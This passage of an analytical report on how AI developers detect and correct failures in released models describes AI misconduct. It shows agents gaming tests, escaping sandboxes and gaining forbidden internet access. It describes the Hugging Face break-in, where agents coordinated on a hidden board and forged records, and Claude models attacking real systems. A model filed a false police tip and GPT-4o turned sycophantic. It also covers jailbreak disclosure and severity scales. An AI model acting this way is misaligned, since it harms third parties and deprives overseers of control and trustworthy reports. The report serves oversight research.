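| How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

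The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, it is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when a flaw will take a long time to fix, but they cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because it would have given an attacker something new. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the jailbreak is CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

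By this reasoning, the results in Amazon's report would probably also count as CJS-0, because weaker models could reproduce them. A government official with such a scale on 12 June would at least have known which test to ask for. But the test takes time, and a scale is no guide to what to do about a dangerous model in the meantime.

Comparing a jailbreak with what other models can do can also leave every company without an urgent reason to fix its own. If five companies' models can all help with the same attack once jailbroken, each company can score its own jailbreak at zero because the other four exist. That score is correct in the sense that a fix by one company alone would barely slow an attacker, who could use the other four models, but it is a poor guide to what the companies should do together.

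The scale is meant to determine how fast a developer responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already in use to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic plans to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The commitment includes no deadline for confirming the severity or finishing the repair.

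### Getting a report to the developer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies make it needlessly hard to report a jailbreak. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. The article also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that AI models will help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. Without a contact at the company, a researcher's report may never reach the people who could act on it. Even FAR.AI, which has such contacts, finds that companies dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide for themselves when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will act.

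OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons only from approved researchers who have signed a secrecy agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. These agreements matter most when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, because it is unclear whether a researcher who has told one company is allowed to warn the others. The first company can then fix its model while the others remain vulnerable. Researchers who refuse to sign may publish the jailbreak instead, which lets attackers try it before any developer has begun a fix.

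Companies may also have a legal reason not to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could help people who sue the developer for negligence.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, anyone can use a jailbreak that is published before the developer has blocked it. They propose that researchers keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. These exceptions would remove most of the delay between companies without giving attackers a working prompt.

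Google thinks disclosure programmes are the wrong solution, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. One lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Another is a form for reporting illegal content, with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works.

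They also reject Google's premise because developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google may be right that a permanent fix takes a long time, but that is no reason to refuse a report that would allow a quick temporary one.

Their argument that secrecy and missing channels lengthen the window of exposure is plausible, but it rests mainly on experience and on how the programmes work. Without published repair times, nobody can compare companies that have open channels with companies that don't. Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking may eventually provide some evidence. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay researchers and covers only one model and one kind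 of harm.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer at once, and publish how long developers took to fix each model's jailbreaks. Parts of such a system already exist. CERT/CC has published a note on two jailbreaks that affected several companies' AI services, and in July 2026 researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. But AI companies don't have to take part, so the repair times may stay private even if the companies receive the reports.

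## How quickly a released model can be withdrawn

A developer that cannot repair a model in time can still withdraw it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, engineers can send all requests to an earlier version or reject them, so nobody can exploit the flaw while they work on a fix.

Rollback latency is the time from the decision to withdraw a model or an update until users can no longer reach it. Before that decision, somebody has to notice the harm, and somebody with enough authority has to decide that it justifies the disruption. In the few cases with published times, switching users to another version usually takes less time than noticing and deciding together. Microsoft, which sells access to many companies' models through its Azure cloud, can move a customer with reserved capacity to a replacement model in 20 to 30 minutes without interrupting the service. Users lost access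 to Fable 5 about four and a half hours after the US government's order, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### Restrictions short of a shutdown

A developer who can only shut a model down completely will hesitate to do so. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) therefore describes five kinds of restriction that a developer can combine. Each works much better if the developer has prepared for it.

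| Restriction | Example | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Ban an account, or admit only approved customers | A way to identify users, including those who reach the model through another company's app |
| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | A list of customers to exempt, such as emergency services |
| On capabilities | Filter out dangerous answers | Tested filters, and a check on which customers' applications would break |
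| On uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | Terms that allow the ban, and checks on who the customers are |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, or cut the power to its servers | Fallback systems, and a person authorised to act at any hour |

A narrow restriction can be quick and cause little disruption if it addresses what went wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of Google, which discovered a problem with the pictures its Gemini model generated in February 2024 and paused only its images of people. In January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image tool to paying users after people had used it to make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent, but one expert told Fortune (2026) that this would not stop anyone willing to pay for a month's subscription.

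Much of the preparation O'Brien and colleagues recommend is meant to speed up the decision to withdraw a model. They want developers to agree on thresholds in advance, such as evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous pathogen. Crossing that threshold would lead to an emergency meeting, after which safety-critical customers would keep the model and everyone else would get an older one. They want software to act automatically when a meeting would take too long, and cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

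In one invented case, a model starts giving customers answers unrelated to their questions at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. The chief executive is asleep, so the leader of the security team on duty consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also addresses speed and sets a design rule that noticing a dangerous action and intervening must together take less time than the AI system needs to carry it out. People can't meet that rule if an agent finishes the action in seconds.

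Developers also have reasons to delay withdrawing a model. A withdrawal can break customers' applications and send those customers to a competitor, and customers may sue if their contracts don't allow the withdrawal. If every company's model has the same flaw, the first company to act takes these losses while the others gain its customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contracts that permit emergency restrictions, and perhaps a shared fund like the ones shipowners use to insure one another.

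Public commitments are vague about when a developer would withdraw a model. One developer promised to remove a model from the market "as a last resort", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for not specifying what would trigger this. US law doesn't settle this either. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the executive order on AI signed a week before the Fable 5 directive does not specify who may order a company to halt a deployment.

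### The sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one of the company's own withdrawals in detail. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

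Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. The company chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

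The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched the early signs over the next two days, and by Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm without changing the model. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

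Even an instant switch would have shortened the four days between Friday and Tuesday by only about a quarter. A test for sycophancy before the release might have prevented the episode. Users' ratings were a poor way to detect this failure, because users' preference for agreeable answers helped cause it and also made the trial look like a success.

Wide use revealed within days what OpenAI's tests had missed, but it also exposed a very large number of people to the mistake. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

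After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when the testers' judgement is the only evidence. It said it would let some volunteers try certain updates early and would announce even subtle changes. These measures should make such withdrawals rarer, but none would make the next rollback faster.

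### Grok on X, July 2025

Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X when users mention it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and wrote antisemitic replies, sometimes without prompting. xAI traced this to an update that went live at about 11 pm Pacific time the night before. The update added a set of old instructions to the model's input for each post, without changing the model itself. Under one instruction, Grok was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Under others, it was to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists who wrote to it.

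Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and tested Grok's instructions to find which lines were responsible. At 3:13 pm they switched Grok off on X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the chatbot seemed to stop writing text first and kept producing images for a while. xAI's other Grok services kept running.

xAI did not need to know the cause before switching the bot off. A company that investigates first may be hoping to avoid an outage, which is reasonable for a small fault, but Grok was publishing its answers to everyone on X in the meantime.

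Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok was answering posts again by the time xAI apologised, late on Friday 11 July, or shortly afterwards. xAI had deleted the old instructions and tested the repaired system on simulations of the posts that had triggered Grok's behaviour. xAI did not say what time it noticed the problem, so the times for Grok in this table assume it did so between 6 am and noon.

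| Step | GPT-4o update | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | About 2 days after the full rollout | 7 to 13 hours |
| Deciding | Hours for the prompt change, up to a day for the rollback | 3 to 9 hours |
| Switching | About 24 hours | Apparently short |
| Restoring the service | No outage, because users went straight to the earlier version | Up to about 4 days |

The figures for Grok also assume that the problem began when xAI says it did. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If that change contributed, the problem went unnoticed for days.

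This was also Grok's second such failure in two months. In May, after Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised checks to prevent anyone from changing it without review. Those checks did not stop a code update from adding instructions in July. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office, lawmakers asked what the checks had been.

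### Customers who depend on the model

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many applications to depend on it, and they worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that customers depend on. Pausing a model that hasn't been released disrupts even less, as when OpenAI paused a long-running model that was in limited internal use.

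A clinic might use an AI agent, built on a hosted model, to sort patients' messages by urgency and book appointments for the most serious cases. If the developer shuts the model down overnight, messages pile up until a receptionist notices. If the developer substitutes an older model, the agent keeps working but may rate urgency differently, which is harder to spot than an outage. The model may also be withdrawn after the agent has cancelled one patient's appointment to make room for another but before it has booked the replacement.

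O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The law firm Steptoe drew a similar lesson from the loss of Fable 5 and advised its readers not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Customers who follow this advice also make it easier for a developer to withdraw a model, because the shutdown does them less harm.

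A model may also be available through several services. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers through its API, as OpenAI (2026) had announced. Microsoft scheduled the last standard version of GPT-4o on Azure for retirement on 1 October, more than seven months later, and customers who had trained their own variants could keep some of them running until October 2027.

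Microsoft normally gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires an established model. It upgrades many customers automatically, region by region, but those with reserved capacity have to arrange the move themselves. Microsoft can shorten the notice if a model has security problems, so an emergency withdrawal should take much less than 60 days. Still, a developer that announces a model's withdrawal may control only some of the places where people use it.

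### Users who want the old model back

OpenAI had tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT once before, when it introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested at once, and three days later the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest. In about 27% of them, the writer expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, for instance as a companion, and in about 13% the writer described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts and were all in English, so they show why some people objected but not how common the feeling was. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it (Small, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some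 ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to build their own replacements.

The final retirement therefore came six months after the first attempt. OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to an emergency, and users might have accepted the removal more readily if the company had announced a serious danger. But a removal is harder to explain to users when they enjoy the flaw behind it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers users' attachment to a model a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This can happen even if the model has no goal of staying in service.

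The users' complaint also has some merit. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts and argues that a technically newer model does not necessarily replace what people valued in the old one. If a developer gives users notice and help in moving during routine retirements, they may trust it more when it has to withdraw a model without notice.

Going back to an older version also brings back that version's flaws. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the sycophantic update with an earlier GPT-4o, which it described as more balanced. Several lawsuits over deaths have since named GPT-4o, and OpenAI later said that GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. The lawsuits don't establish that the restored version caused any death, but it still had the problem. An old model may also lack defences against newer jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues therefore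 include the option of also withdrawing previous versions if the developer can't tell whether they share the fault.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model only from computers that it or a partner company controls. Once the parameters are published or stolen, the developer can no longer shut down the systems that other people build with them, as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes. Open-weight models can still be corrected in some ways, depending on where each copy runs.

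| Correction | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight copy on a cloud service | Open-weight copy on a user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a harmful user | The developer can | The cloud company can | Nobody can |
| Filter requests and answers | The developer can | The cloud company or its customer can | Only the user can |
| Install a corrected version | The developer can | The cloud company or its customer can | Only the user can |
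| Stop the model running | The developer can | The cloud company can | Only the user can |

The developer can still take down the flawed version, publish a better one and warn everybody who might have a copy. This protects people who download the model later and those who choose to update. It is a reasonable remedy for a model that gives wrong drug doses in ordinary use, because the people running it want it to work. However, they may take as long to install the new version as they do to install software patches. The remedy does almost nothing to stop someone who keeps the old version because its safeguards are easy to remove. An agent that takes harmful actions by itself falls between these cases. Its operator will usually want the fix but may not hear of it or realise that the agent needs it.

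Cloud companies have more power than the developer to withdraw an open-weight model. Microsoft scheduled its hosted copy of DeepSeek-R1 for retirement in August 2026, and didn't need permission from anyone who had downloaded the model elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues say that most AI systems in large-scale use run on computers owned by cloud companies, and that these companies could help detect and shut down harmful uses of open models. This approach doesn't work if a model is small enough to run on a user's own hardware or if a cloud company refuses to help.

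Open copies can also force a developer to withdraw a model it does control. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, attackers use one company's leaked model to develop ways past the filters on a second company's hosted model. The second company can't fix the filters fast enough and has to take its model offline.

### Whether a release can be undone

A developer can always stop a hosted model from answering future requests by switching it off, which gives hosted models a real advantage over open ones. But switching a model off or restoring an earlier version does not undo the effects of its past responses. xAI began deleting Grok's posts, but news organisations had already quoted them. Turkey had blocked some access to Grok, and Poland was planning to report xAI to the European Commission. People who received impulsive advice from ChatGPT over the weekend could have followed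 it before the rollback on Monday.

O'Brien and colleagues write that if a user is working with a model to design a pathogen, the developer may be able to contain the incident by disabling that user's account. Once the user has circulated the design, containment has failed. Withdrawing the model can then prevent other users from getting similar help, but it can't take back the design.

Withdrawing a model is most useful against harm that builds up with each hour of use. If the first few answers do nearly all the damage, withdrawing it within minutes may be no better than withdrawing it after days.

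After switching off a model, a developer that has kept records can look for people who received harmful answers before the withdrawal, much as a company searches for intruders after installing a patch. The developer can then warn a user who was misled, or report one who was planning an attack. Anthropic required customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Keeping such records reduces customers' privacy, and it doesn't help the developer find people who got the answer from somebody else.

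## Failures in which the model itself causes the harm

A developer can withdraw a model or trace the people it harmed only after somebody notices a problem. A jailbreak or software flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, so there may be time to notice it first. A misaligned agent acts on its own flaw without an attacker, as soon as a task gives it the opportunity, and it works at machine speed.

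Suppose the clinic tells its booking agent to keep the doctors' days full, and the agent starts cancelling the appointments of patients who often arrive late, two an hour. The patients assume the clinic meant to cancel, so nobody reports a fault. A receptionist notices after a week and needs an hour to switch the agent off. By then it has cancelled 338 appointments, 336 of them before anyone noticed. Halving the time to notice would have prevented 168 cancellations, compared with one for halving the time to switch the agent off.

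The most important quantity is therefore the detection lag, the time from the first harmful act until someone able to respond understands it. The lag continues if someone reads an alert but dismisses it.

### A pause that worked

The best argument that such failures can be corrected comes from the long-running model that OpenAI paused during limited internal use. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone on hard problems for very long periods, and the company's existing tests had missed some of the model's later behavior.

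In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to post on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model, which got past it through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The model told the user what it was doing.

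OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. Older controls judged each action separately. OpenAI then restored limited access.

Before restoring access, OpenAI ran the model again in a few of the settings where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. It gave no figures, and the replays were inexact because the model doesn't do the same thing every time. One miss was low in severity partly by luck, because the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out. Still, OpenAI saw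 no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is better evidence than the replay.

Correction worked here because few people were using the model, OpenAI was watching them, and a pause affected no customers. But it couldn't reverse the spread of the GitHub post. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one of those entries during another company's test. The spread did no damage because the post contained a useful training method, but a password in it would have spread just as easily.

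OpenAI didn't say when the failures happened or when it paused the model, so the detection lag in its best case is unknown.

### The Hugging Face incident, May to July 2026

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, it found evidence that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. This time it has released enough dates to measure the lags.

On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal software store that many of them could reach, although OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. By 26 May some agents had also gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, and around then an internal team noticed both problems. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation of the models' hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

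The agents used the software store so heavily that it became unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the store, and it lists the repair as complete on 8 July, the day the agents regained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Another alert followed on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report.

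| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | Alert on 19 July | 68 days |
| A team notices messages and internet access, about 26 May | Alert on 19 July | about 54 days |
| First alert, 27 June | Alert on 19 July | 22 days |
| Rebuilt store comes online, 6 July | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | 47 hours |
| Repair complete, 8 July | Alert on 19 July | 11 days |
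| First leak from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, 20 July | 9 days |
| Alert on 19 July | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert on 19 July | Public disclosure, 21 July | 2 days |

For much of the 68 days, somebody at OpenAI knew part of what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In the correction loop, judging the severity of the behaviour was a bigger problem than detecting it. The leaders who handled the July incident either did not know of the agents' message board or did not grasp its significance, although other staff had seen it in May and the June responders had identified it. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

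The responders' judgement in June is easier to understand given what they knew at the time. The evaluation tested whether models could hack, so staff expected to see activity that looked like hacking. OpenAI also describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, so the responders had no earlier case to compare it with.

The July repair was a sound response to an ordinary break-in. OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used, removed the exposed credentials and warned the maker of the software. But the repair did not remove the agents' reason for looking for openings. OpenAI gave the same kinds of agents the same kinds of tasks, and they found another way out. The new store had been online for 47 hours, and OpenAI had paused some evaluations for part of that time.

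Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, two days after the first leak, and announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies didn't find out until 20 July that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

Nine days is shorter than Mandiant's median of 14 for intrusions in general, but these agents moved faster than most intruders. They went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On 19 July, in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets.

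Stopping the model everywhere took even longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. To stop a model completely, a developer has to know where every copy is running, even on its own computers.

### Why the agents went so far

OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour, using about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

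They found that the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on a test. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents also had budgets large enough to keep working for days, so they could try things that a model with a smaller budget would never have reached.

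The agents then combined their efforts through the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have.

The last cause was the agents' mistaken belief that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained by cheating. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using one, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

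Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and a few refused to join, but more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the main part of the attack took part. Telling the agents not to break into other companies' systems might have helped, but they had already been told to use only the intended method and put enormous effort into getting round that instruction.

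Each of these causes has an obvious remedy. A developer can remove the impossible tasks, limit the budgets, close the shared channel and tell the agents how it will score them. Developers will find it much harder to foresee that four ordinary features of a test will be dangerous together, and a different combination may cause the next incident. OpenAI also found a cause in the training. The model had sometimes earned rewards by cheating in ways the graders missed, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

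The outside review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt they would have caught any.

### Lags of an hour and lags of months

AISI, the UK testing body, stopped a smaller incident much sooner. It had set models from several companies a hacking exercise on a simulated network and given them internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July 2026, its security team detected unusual data transfers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour of discovering it.

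That hour covers the response but not the delay before detection. The evaluation had started on 25 July, according to OpenAI (2026), so the agents may have been active for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI told OpenAI, whose model was responsible for two of the 19 actions, on 3 August. Even so, a simple alarm worked well. The security team did not need to understand the models' goals to see that data was leaving in an unusual way.

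Anthropic took months to discover that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, it began searching the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. By the next day it had found three such incidents, the earliest from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

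Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is fair for much of what happened, since a model that believes a target is fictional has some excuse for attacking it. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

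By then, Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it before the registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. This ended the exposure before Anthropic knew about it.

The incidents went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, counting from April, but Anthropic found them in two days once it looked. Routine searches could therefore have found them much sooner. The first search didn't find everything, however. A later scan of 481 million transcripts identified four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

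On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of lesser cases. In one, it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the police tip form with a claim to have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not thought to forbid submitting forms. The tip was dated 18 July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police had treated the tip as spam and did not investigate it, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

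In other cases from the same review, models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or bypassed restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world effects of all these cases as minimal.

Weeks can pass after a breach is detected before the affected organization is told, as happened with an Australian government website. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, at an address for security reports from the public. Staff first saw the email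 almost 36 hours later, and the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

These dates, from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), span 88 days. OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for up to 54 of them. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency, which took the last five. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. But throughout those 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

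| Incident | Time until the developer or tester noticed | Further time until it told others |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | Up to 3 days | 6 days (OpenAI) |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day (Hugging Face) |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days (the agency) |
| Anthropic's evaluations | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days (the organisations) |

A developer can finish correcting its model while the second column is still growing. OpenAI could retrain or retire its agent in August without Australia's help, but only the agency could close the hole in its portal or check whether anything else had gone through it.

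### Before release is not before exposure

Most of these failures happened in training, testing or internal research. In the three cases where outsiders suffered a serious break-in, the models were running without the safeguards in customers' versions. Arbaugh and colleagues dated the birth of a software flaw from when the product might be in use outside internal testing. That works for the booking program, which can't leak patients' records until a clinic enters some, but an agent with internet access can harm outsiders as soon as a laboratory starts running it.

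Testing can be more dangerous than public release. Developers switch off safeguards during hacking evaluations to see what the model could do without them. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the systems around it, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This suggests that the public versions of these models were much safer than the ones in the laboratory.

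Testing a capable agent already exposes other people to it, which is a problem for critics of deploy-then-fix, who often want developers to find failures by testing before release. Defenders of the policy can argue that limited internal use is a safe trial before release. The case of the long-running model supports them, but the Hugging Face incident does not. Both cases involved OpenAI models and overlapped in time. The main difference affecting how quickly the problems were detected was that OpenAI was monitoring the long-running model's work, but was not running the monitors that read its models' reasoning on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident.

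Isolating the tests more strictly would reduce the exposure but make them less realistic. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. AISI had allowed access because real attackers have it, and a model that can't reach the internet in testing may show its worst behaviour only after release.

### What monitoring can catch

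There is good evidence that developers could greatly shorten the lag. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases, most of them from before the summer of 2026, in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if somebody had applied it. The main difficulty was noticing the failures, since METR also thinks agents were far from able to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

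OpenAI's models write out their reasoning as they work, and other AI systems monitor it for signs of trouble. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident. An alert also wouldn't have helped if staff had again decided to let the run continue.

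OpenAI therefore now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, the uncertainty that let the run continue in June would have stopped it.

Responding within an hour would have prevented most of the damage at Hugging Face, which built up over two days. But on 11 July, an agent shared leaked credentials with the other agents 26 minutes after the first leak from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI is working towards systems that shut down severe cases without waiting for a person, though these will sometimes stop legitimate work.

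METR's finding has limits, which METR partly acknowledges. The catalogue covers only known incidents, so it probably includes few agents that are good at avoiding detection. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

The July agents also came closer to tampering with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found false records of some of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. All the examples they found were small, obvious trials, and the preparations remained visible in the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The outside reviewers are less sure, because a more skilful forgery would have been harder for them to find.

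### Training away the visible signs

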